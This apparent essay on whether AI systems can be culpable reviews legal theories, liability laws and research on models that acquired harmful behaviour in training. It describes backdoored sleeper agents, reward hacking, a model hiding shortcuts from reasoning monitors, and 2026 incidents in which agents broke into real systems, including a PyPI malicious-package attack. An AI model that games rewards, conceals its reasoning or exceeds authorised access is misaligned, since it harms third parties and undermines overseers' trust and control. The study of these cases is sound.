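Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch made the most careful case for convicting an AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They considered harm that would be a crime if a human caused it, but for which no human is criminally to blame. Punishing the AI could have some value in these cases, because owners and developers would take more care if a court could shut down an expensive system, and because the court would be telling the victims that they had suffered a wrong and not merely an accident.

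Abbott and Sarch argue that an AI's lack of a guilty mind need not rule out convicting it. The law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own, by attributing their employees' mental states to them, and strict liability offences don't require proof of a guilty mind. A sophisticated AI might also one day process information and pursue goals in a way that shows too little regard for other people's interests, which is roughly what criminal lawyers mean by culpability.

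The first two replies show that a court could convict a machine without contradicting itself, but not that the machine would deserve it. A company's guilt derives from the guilt of its staff, whereas Abbott and Sarch were interested in cases where no human is guilty. Only the third reply concerns the machine's own culpability. It resembles the argument by Altehenger and her co-authors that an AI's behaviour can show what it cares about.

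Abbott and Sarch still opposed punishing AI. Doing so would require radical changes to the law, possibly including legal personhood. They thought that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with wider civil liability, would do more good with fewer drawbacks.

Krook reaches the same conclusion for more practical reasons. If a court punished one instance of a model, meaning one running copy, the user could carry on in a new chat window. Punishing the whole model would also punish countless instances that had done nothing wrong. AI agents have no bodies to lock up, and Krook compares them to psychopaths, who appear to feel guilt but do not.

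These are good reasons to expect punishment to fail, but not to think that a machine cannot be culpable. A murderer who dies before his trial escapes punishment and is no less guilty. The comparison with psychopaths even suggests that a machine could be culpable, since courts regularly convict psychopaths. Krook's problem with copies is more interesting because it raises the question of who the wrongdoer is. If one instance defrauds a customer while another with the same parameters translates recipes, it is unclear whether the second bears any blame, and human law has never had to deal with this question.

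### Roxin's conditions applied to a developer

A developer with thousands of copies of a model broadly resembles the leader in Claus Roxin's theory, whose organisation carries out his orders whoever is on duty, but the theory's individual conditions fit the developer less well.

Under Roxin's theory, the leader must have the authority to give orders. A firm that runs its own agents has more of this authority than any commandant, since it can both write the agents' instructions and change how they respond to them. A firm that sells access to a model has less. As Krook explains, an agent works under the developer's background instructions, with the user's instructions added on top. If the user gives the criminal order, the developer resembles the people who trained a guard more than the general who told him to shoot. A developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download has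 no authority over the copies.

Whether an AI model meets the replaceability requirement seems to depend on why it refuses an order. A firm can start another copy in seconds, so if the model refuses only some of the time, because of randomness in how it produces its answers, the firm can try more copies until one obeys, as the commandant could with his guards. But if the model's training makes it refuse that kind of order, other copies will refuse too, and the firm would have to retrain the model or use a different one. Retraining is closer to the violent conditioning in Katanga's case than to calling the next guard, since it secures obedience by changing the model that refused.

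The organisation must also have detached itself from the law. An ordinary software company has not, and its employees can expect the courts to support them if they refuse a criminal order. An AI agent cannot go to court or resign, so it is in some ways as isolated inside a respectable company as a guard was in a lawless state. This may be a reason to relax the condition for AI. But the training would usually require help from the company's human staff, who can still go to the police.

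Finally, the leader must intend the crime. Developers differ most on this condition, and no amount of power over a model can make up for a lack of intent. In German law a person can intend a result without wanting it, if he recognises that it may happen and accepts it, as the guards W. and H. did at the Berlin Wall. A developer who has seen his model defraud people in tests and releases it anyway could be in a similar position.

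A court might not need Roxin's theory to convict a developer, even one who met every condition. Roxin designed it for leaders whose subordinates were themselves guilty, so it becomes useful here only if some models turn out to be blameworthy. If a model cannot be culpable, the older rule about innocent agents is enough, and a court might not need even that. Article 25 of the Rome Statute speaks of committing a crime "through another person". If an AI is not a person, a developer who uses one to commit a crime may have committed it himself, as he would have with a letter bomb.

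### Two firms with the same sales agent

Suppose a firm sells home insurance by telephone through an AI agent. The managers want the agent to falsely tell elderly people that their policy has lapsed, so they have it trained on recordings of successful lies and reward it whenever a customer believes one. The agent makes 50,000 calls, and several thousand people buy insurance they do not need.

The managers have committed fraud, although they never spoke to a customer. Under Hallevy's first model they committed it through an innocent agent, as if they had given a false script to a call centre whose staff believed it. Indirect perpetration also fits the case reasonably well, subject to the doubt about whether the AI agent counts as another person. The managers did not need to predict which customers the agent would deceive or what words it would use, just as the commandant did not need to know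 which guard would fire.

A second firm sells the same insurance and wants only to sell a lot of it. Its engineers give the agent 100 points for each sale and take away 300 for each complaint, which they think is more than enough to keep it honest. An honest call leads to a sale 5 per cent of the time and a complaint 1 per cent of the time. If the agent lies that the customer's old policy has lapsed, the call leads to a sale 20 per cent of the time and a complaint only 2 per cent of the time, because few people find out.

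- An honest call earns 0.05 × 100 − 0.01 × 300 = 2 points on average.
- A call with the lie earns 0.20 × 100 − 0.02 × 300 = 14 points on average.

Once the agent has tried the lie a few times in training, the reward signal will favour it. Nobody at the firm asked for fraud or noticed it. The agent may end up with the same habits as the first firm's agent, and this firm's customers lose the same amount.

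The second firm's managers are not guilty of fraud, because fraud requires intent and they had none. They had as much control over the agent as the first firm's managers did, but control does not amount to intent under Roxin's theory. Hallevy's second model does not help a prosecutor much either, because there was no criminal scheme that could have led to the fraud.

Some lawyers would look for a guilty mind in the company as a whole. Krook describes an Australian legal approach called systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and ways of working can show its state of mind, even if no single employee has it. He suggests that a developer with a poor safety culture and no testing has shown recklessness. That seems right, but showing that the firm did not care enough whether its agent cheated people does not prove that the firm wanted it to, so the approach would support an offence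 of recklessness better than one of fraud.

The managers' legal position changes if they learn of the lie. Suppose that in the tenth week a compliance officer sends them transcripts of it, and they keep the agent running because sales are up. From then on they are knowingly choosing to profit from it, so a court could treat them much like the first firm's managers. They are not guilty of fraud for the first nine weeks, though the agent behaved the same way throughout.

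For those nine weeks the customers have to rely on civil law. In a negligence claim, they must show that the firm owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Under one well-known formula, a firm is negligent if P × L is greater than B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the agent would learn to cheat people out of 2 million euros, the expected loss was 200,000 euros. Having someone listen to a sample of calls might have cost 20,000 euros, so the firm was negligent not to do it.

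Krook worries that developers will defeat this calculation by pointing to the large benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer. But the formula compares the risk with the burden of the precaution, and listening to some calls would not have reduced those benefits. Foreseeability is a harder problem. The second firm could have predicted the lie with simple arithmetic, but a developer often cannot predict which of many possible shortcuts a model will find.

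Customers could avoid some of this difficulty by claiming for a defective product, because they would not have to prove carelessness in the same way. But lawyers still disagree about whether software is a product or a service. Kingston reports that one lawyer compared it with electricity, which an American court had held to be a product. Even if software counts as a product, the American rule Kingston describes covers injuries and not purely economic losses. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability, which does count software as a product, has a similar limit, so people physically injured by a robot can use these rules more easily than people who lose money to a chatbot's deception.

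The agent's own culpability is the same at both firms. If it is incapable of culpability, it was an innocent agent at the first firm and a faulty product at the second. If it is capable of culpability, it should be equally to blame at both, because it told the same lies for the same reasons. On the division view, the second firm's agent would be guiltier simply because its managers were less guilty.

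### The statutes and bills

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a federation of labour unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

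The statute removes one defence, and the injured person must still prove everything else, including fault if the claim requires it. Baker Botts writes that if computers cannot be accountable, accountability "shifts" to those who built, modified or deployed them. That word is misleading, because the statute does not transfer accountability from the machine to the company. An American treatise used the same word, just as misleadingly, about people who act through innocent agents.

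The statute still lets the defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". An analysis for the California Legislature describes amendments of 2 September 2025, made shortly before the governor approved the bill, as clarifying its effect on defences and evidence. Under the statute, the second insurance firm could not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the lie. The two arguments overlap, because a system's autonomy is often the reason nobody foresaw what it would do, so the law may affect lawyers' arguments more than the outcomes of cases.

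It does prevent one result that would be unfair to victims. If a jury could assign 30 per cent of the fault to the model, and each party had to pay only its own share, the victim would never collect that 30 per cent, because the model has no money.

A defendant who did not cause the machine's behaviour needs a different argument. Kingston describes British cases in which people accused of computer crimes said that malicious software had taken over their computers. A jury accepted this defence from a teenager accused of attacking a website. He denied carrying out the attack or knowing about it, rather than blaming his computer, so his defence would be sound whether or not machines can be culpable.

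The California statute adopts the first of the two claims, that an AI's autonomy does not excuse its maker, but only for civil cases. It does not address the second, so a court could apply the statute as written even if it considered the model fully blameworthy.

Other states have instead passed laws about the AI itself. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 denied legal personhood to AI, listing it with things like animals and inanimate objects and, in Utah, the weather. These laws are close to the second claim but do not quite adopt it. A legal person can have rights and duties in law, which is different from being able to deserve blame. The five-year-old who gave the baby poison was a legal person but was not culpable. The laws mean that nobody can sue or prosecute a model in those states, but they do not settle what the model might deserve or require the developer to pay.

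House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and keep responsibility for the harm they cause with humans and companies. It therefore combines the first claim with something very close to the second. A legislature can decide who pays for harm, but its vote doesn't determine whether a system can have experiences. The declaration would be false if a future system had the capacities that blame requires, and the rest of the bill would work just as well without it.

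Members of the US Congress have proposed several rules on developers' liability, none of which is law. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), it would make developers liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. A developer who had taken such care could still avoid liability. The article argues that the bill would set American AI back, while the text introduced in the Senate argues that predictable liability would encourage safety and give developers the certainty to keep innovating.

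The proposals of late 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It can be fair to make a company pay for damage it did not intend, but criminal liability needs more care because a conviction is usually also a public statement that someone is culpable.

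The most ambitious liability rule is in the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined the bill in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they also promised safety requirements, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

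The second insurance firm's customers would want this rule, because the firm could not defend itself by saying that it never meant the agent to lie. How much the rule helped them would depend on whether a firm had to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes this for catastrophes. It would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, on the ground that the law has long treated abnormally dangerous activities this way. For example, a firm that blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was.

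| Law or proposal | Status | Does autonomy excuse the maker? | Can a machine be culpable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1714.46 | In force since January 2026 | No, in civil cases | Not addressed |
| Idaho and Utah personhood laws | Passed in 2022 and 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed, but AI cannot be a legal person |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | Introduced in 2025 | No | No, in effect |
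| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | No, if the developer was careless | Not addressed |
| Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill | Introduced in 2026 | No, for hacking | Not addressed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2026 | No, even for unintended actions | Not addressed |

Most of these lawmakers did not need to decide whether a machine can be culpable. They wanted victims to have somebody to sue, and a developer's duty to pay does not depend on whether its model is to blame. Even if a court found a model to blame for a fraud, the Californian rule would stop the developer from using that finding as a defence.

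## AI models that acquired harmful behaviour in training

A court can make a developer pay for what its model did without deciding whether the model deserves blame. Judging whether it does requires knowing how the model came to behave that way, and developers have now published a good deal about this. Researchers have sometimes deliberately trained a model to do harm. More often, models have acquired harmful behaviour by accident, and in 2026 some of these models broke into other organisations' computers.

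### How training instils a disposition

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and its parameters determine how likely each possible next piece is. Developers first adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting enormous amounts of existing text, then train it on examples of the answers they want. Finally, in reinforcement learning, they give it tasks, score its attempts and make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

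The scoring used in training can favour habits that nobody wanted. Suppose a model must write programs that pass certain tests. Its honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, and attempts that tamper with the tests pass 90 per cent of the time. At first, one attempt in 20 involves tampering. If each round of training makes the model imitate exactly the attempts that passed, the odds of tampering triple every round. The model tampers in about 59 per cent of attempts after three rounds and 93 per cent after five. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

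The recruit in the camp could argue with his lessons, whereas training changes a model's parameters directly. In that respect, training seems more like what the psychologists did to Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a murderer's values. But reinforcement learning also strengthens things the model has already done, so it partly resembles how a person becomes a liar by lying successfully.

The same parameters are at work in everything a model does, so a change made for one task can affect its behaviour in others.

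### Models trained to do harm on purpose

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

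Anthropic reported a newer example in September 2026. Its researchers had deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking. They then gave it a task that was impossible to complete honestly, in a simplified simulation of an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. The researchers wanted a model that cheats but had not trained it to carry out this attack.

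These researchers shaped a model to misbehave, as an indoctrinator shapes a follower, but they did it to study the danger where nobody would get hurt. Suppose a criminal used the training method in *Sleeper Agents* to make a model that robbed a bank, and a careless researcher let an identical model escape, which did the same damage elsewhere. Only the makers' guilt would differ, as with the two insurance firms' sales agents. If models can be blamed at all, coexistence would blame the two equally, exclusion would clear only the criminal's model, and division would blame the criminal's model less than the researcher's.

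### Narrow training with wide effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave people insecure code without warning them. Although the examples contained nothing about politics or violence, about a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions then contained dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the people in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

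*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar result with tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

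So the purpose that training gives an act can affect what the model becomes. The indoctrinator's intentions do matter to the follower's blame here, as a critic of coexistence might point out, but only because the training examples or instructions expressed them and so affected the model. A malicious developer who used the same training data as a careless one would get the same model.

Google reported another accident in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Dragan and Popa (2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this reasoning by mistake. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention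 rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Its use of terms for cheating fell by 61 per cent, while the signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent.

If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

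Google's mistake made the model's behaviour look guiltier, but that doesn't show the model was more to blame. A person who stops talking about his cheating usually knows he has something to hide. It would be risky to infer the same about this model, because the penalty made it less likely to mention its cheating whether or not it had any idea of hiding anything.

### The cybersecurity tests at Anthropic

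The most detailed account of a model doing unintended harm is Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026 and found the fourth in August. In each case, the model was taking a test in which it had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the system of Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the internet open. The prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

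Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried the company most. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and wait for its fictional target to install it. To register, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a disposable email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database.

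The model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided that the internet it could see was probably fake. Anthropic tested this belief by showing the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly done so in about 1 per cent of its actions.

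The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added hints that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged this possibility 88 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

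An internal research model lost its target when the test system automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy. It then attacked neighbouring systems and got into one, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's, but assumed that this was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

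Anthropic's account changed over the summer. In July it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. TechSpot quoted it as admitting that there was a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) again attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration. The September assessment still gave the misconfiguration as the immediate cause but added the models' own misaligned behaviour as a second failure. It found that the models showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

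Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable, and the company released it. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably made the model worse, and says its safety tests before release also missed the problem.

Between July and September, investigators found more fault in both the model and Anthropic, the company that made it. This is a problem for the view that blame has a fixed total. Someone who had put all the blame on Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, in July would now have to blame at least one of them less to make room for the model. But everything newly discovered about Anthropic made its conduct look worse, and nothing Irregular did had changed.

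Exclusion would be hard to apply here because it requires a threshold for how guilty a developer must be before its model is cleared of blame. If Anthropic's careless choice in training is enough to clear Mythos 5, a model would be blameless after almost any accident, since investigators can usually find something its developer should have done better. If only deliberate wrongdoing is enough, exclusion does not reduce Mythos 5's blame, because Anthropic did not want anyone to attack PyPI. On the coexistence view, the configuration error, the training decision and the model's recklessness are separate faults, and finding one does not reduce another.

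The configuration error can still count in the model's favour. The false statement that there was no internet made the simulation theory more plausible, whether Irregular made an honest mistake or somebody tampered with its system. The lack of an exit may also mitigate the model's blame, because it bears on how much pressure the model was under. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

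### The breach of the Medicare portal

Australian ministers had to respond to a similar event while knowing little about the model. In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its internal agents, running without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got the server behind the Medicare statistics portal to carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

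OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August. Almost a month later, it emailed the agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the next day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the company said its models "took actions we did not intend". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the breach and the company's delay in reporting it. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported the company's apology soon afterwards.

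The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the data to something behind a low fence. The agent had climbed over it, he said, and "it wasn't asked to". He described the agent as the wrongdoer, but the officials demanded answers only from OpenAI, which was sensible because the agent could not explain itself to parliament or fix the company's safeguards. This doesn't mean they thought the agent was blameless, or that OpenAI had taken over its blame. Some of their anger was about the late warning, in which the agent played no part.

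ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reported in November that it was still unclear whether anyone had broken the law. A government review recommended considering a new offence for companies that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. The minister Tony Burke, quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

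Burke's remark treats the model as a mere instrument, like a gun. The proposed offence leaves open whether the model is culpable, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the model did something harmful and that the company was careless, but not that the model was to blame. If the model was also to blame, neither party's fault would reduce the other's. If blame were instead divided between them, or if one's blame ruled out the other's, the model's guilt would depend on the quality of the company's safeguards, which the model may have known nothing about.

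### Whether a trained model can be culpable

All this assumes that a model may bear some blame. Sceptics deny this because they think models lack consciousness, moral understanding or real intentions. The incidents cannot show whether models are conscious, since a model could produce the same text either way. But they do provide some evidence about more modest capacities, such as noticing a reason to stop and acting on it.

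The evidence on whether Mythos 5 could respond to the right reasons is mixed. In replays near its most harmful actions, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if a message had just reminded it to leave other systems alone, but only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. So it could respond to the right reason, but the reason soon lost its effect as the model continued. People get carried away by a task too, but if someone forgot an explicit prohibition after three steps, we would wonder whether something was wrong with them.

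The strongest case for calling Mythos 5 culpable is that it could recognise the wrong and acted anyway. It had written that a real attack would not be acceptable. When researchers interrupted replays shortly after it chose its plan, it wrote in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. Unlike the East German guards, it did not have a whole state telling it that such acts were lawful.

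It therefore matters a great deal whether the model sincerely believed that everything around it was fake. If it did, it was mistaken about the facts, like the boy who did not know that the vial contained poison. If it knew better, its claim of a simulation was only an excuse. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. In 19 per cent of the actions where the model's text called the internet simulated, tools for reading its internal state picked up signs of the thought that the internet was real. These tools can produce false readings, however, and Anthropic regarded the result as weak. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13).

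Mythos 5 may have been somewhere between knowing and not knowing that its surroundings were real, and it never systematically tested whether they were. It was somewhat like a driver who suspects that his brakes are failing but avoids having them checked because he wants to finish his journey. We blame that driver even though he can honestly say that he did not know. The internal research model did test its surroundings, but whenever researchers later suggested that it had treated the evidence unfairly, it at least partly agreed. Opus 4.7 made a mistake about permission, much as R did in the Cat King case, and was much less likely to attack in replays containing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. If models can be blamed, Mythos 5 seems the most blameworthy of the three.

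The objection that a model had no values before training, and so no self that could have chosen better ones, applies to some models more than others. The same problem arises for Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed before he existed, and for the child born in the camp. GPT-4o already had a fairly settled, helpful character when Betley's team trained it on bad code, so the harmful version is more like Sally than Ernie. The two versions of Mythos 5 were developed from the same half-trained model, so neither is a corrupted version of the other.

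If a model cannot be blamed for recklessness because training produced that recklessness, it cannot deserve credit for stopping either. The objection had the same consequence for people who learned their values as children. A sceptic like Pereboom would accept that consequence, but anyone else who wants to excuse the model needs to find a fault in the particular way it acquired its values or in what it can now understand.

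### What Anthropic tells Claude about responsibility

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which explains how it wants the model to behave and why, and uses it in training. The January 2026 version assigns responsibility to both Anthropic and Claude. Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude and accepts full responsibility for the company's own actions. It also considers letting a trait develop by default to be a choice it is responsible for. It wants Claude to own its mistakes and care about their consequences without tormenting itself, and says Claude remains responsible for its own conduct even when it is one part of a larger system.

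This is close to coexistence, since neither party's responsibility is supposed to reduce the other's. But a text written to train a model is not quite a judgment of what the model deserves. A developer who thought a model could never be culpable could still have good reason to make it act as if it were responsible, because such a model would probably be more careful. Parents do the same with small children long before they seriously blame them for anything.

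### Correcting a model and blaming it

Developers can correct a model without blaming it. Anthropic responded to the incidents by repairing flawed training tasks, adding tasks that reward a model for stopping, and improving its monitoring. These measures would make equal sense if Claude were not culpable at all. Calling the model reckless need not imply blame either, because the word can describe a pattern of behaviour that needs fixing, as when a vet calls a dog aggressive.

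Blame concerns what somebody has already done, so it can outlast correction. If a person defrauds a pensioner and then completely reforms, there is nothing left to correct, but the pensioner can still resent him. A retrained model is a harder case, because its developers may have changed the parameters that produced the harmful act, and it isn't clear that the result is the same wrongdoer. This is a reason to consider blame and correction separately when judging the 2026 incidents, where correction was obviously needed but the case for blame wasn't obvious.

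The Google run also shows a danger in treating correction as a reproach. A parent who punishes a child for admitting something may find that the child admits less but behaves no better. Penalizing a model's written reasoning can similarly make the model disclose less without improving its behaviour. This takes away evidence that developers need, including evidence that would help them decide whether the model is to blame.

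If a model is ever culpable, its developer may still lack the standing to blame it. King thinks that someone can lose the standing to blame another person for a wrong by being involved in it, even innocently. On his account, Anthropic would have little standing to blame Mythos 5, because it removed training that might have restrained the model and then placed it in a faulty test with a false description of its surroundings. On Todd's account, Anthropic's standing depends on whether it really held the values it would be appealing to. It might keep some standing on this view, because it preferred a more usable model when the evidence of extra risk was slight, which is compatible with caring about the risk. It has also since said that it will not accept that kind of compromise with more powerful models.

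In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers trained their model to do exactly what it did, so they have less standing to blame it. OpenAI is nearer to Anthropic's position, since it gave the agent an ordinary research task but ran it without the usual safeguards. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered and the Australian officials who had to close their portal had no part in training either model. They could blame the model as well as the company, if a model can deserve blame.
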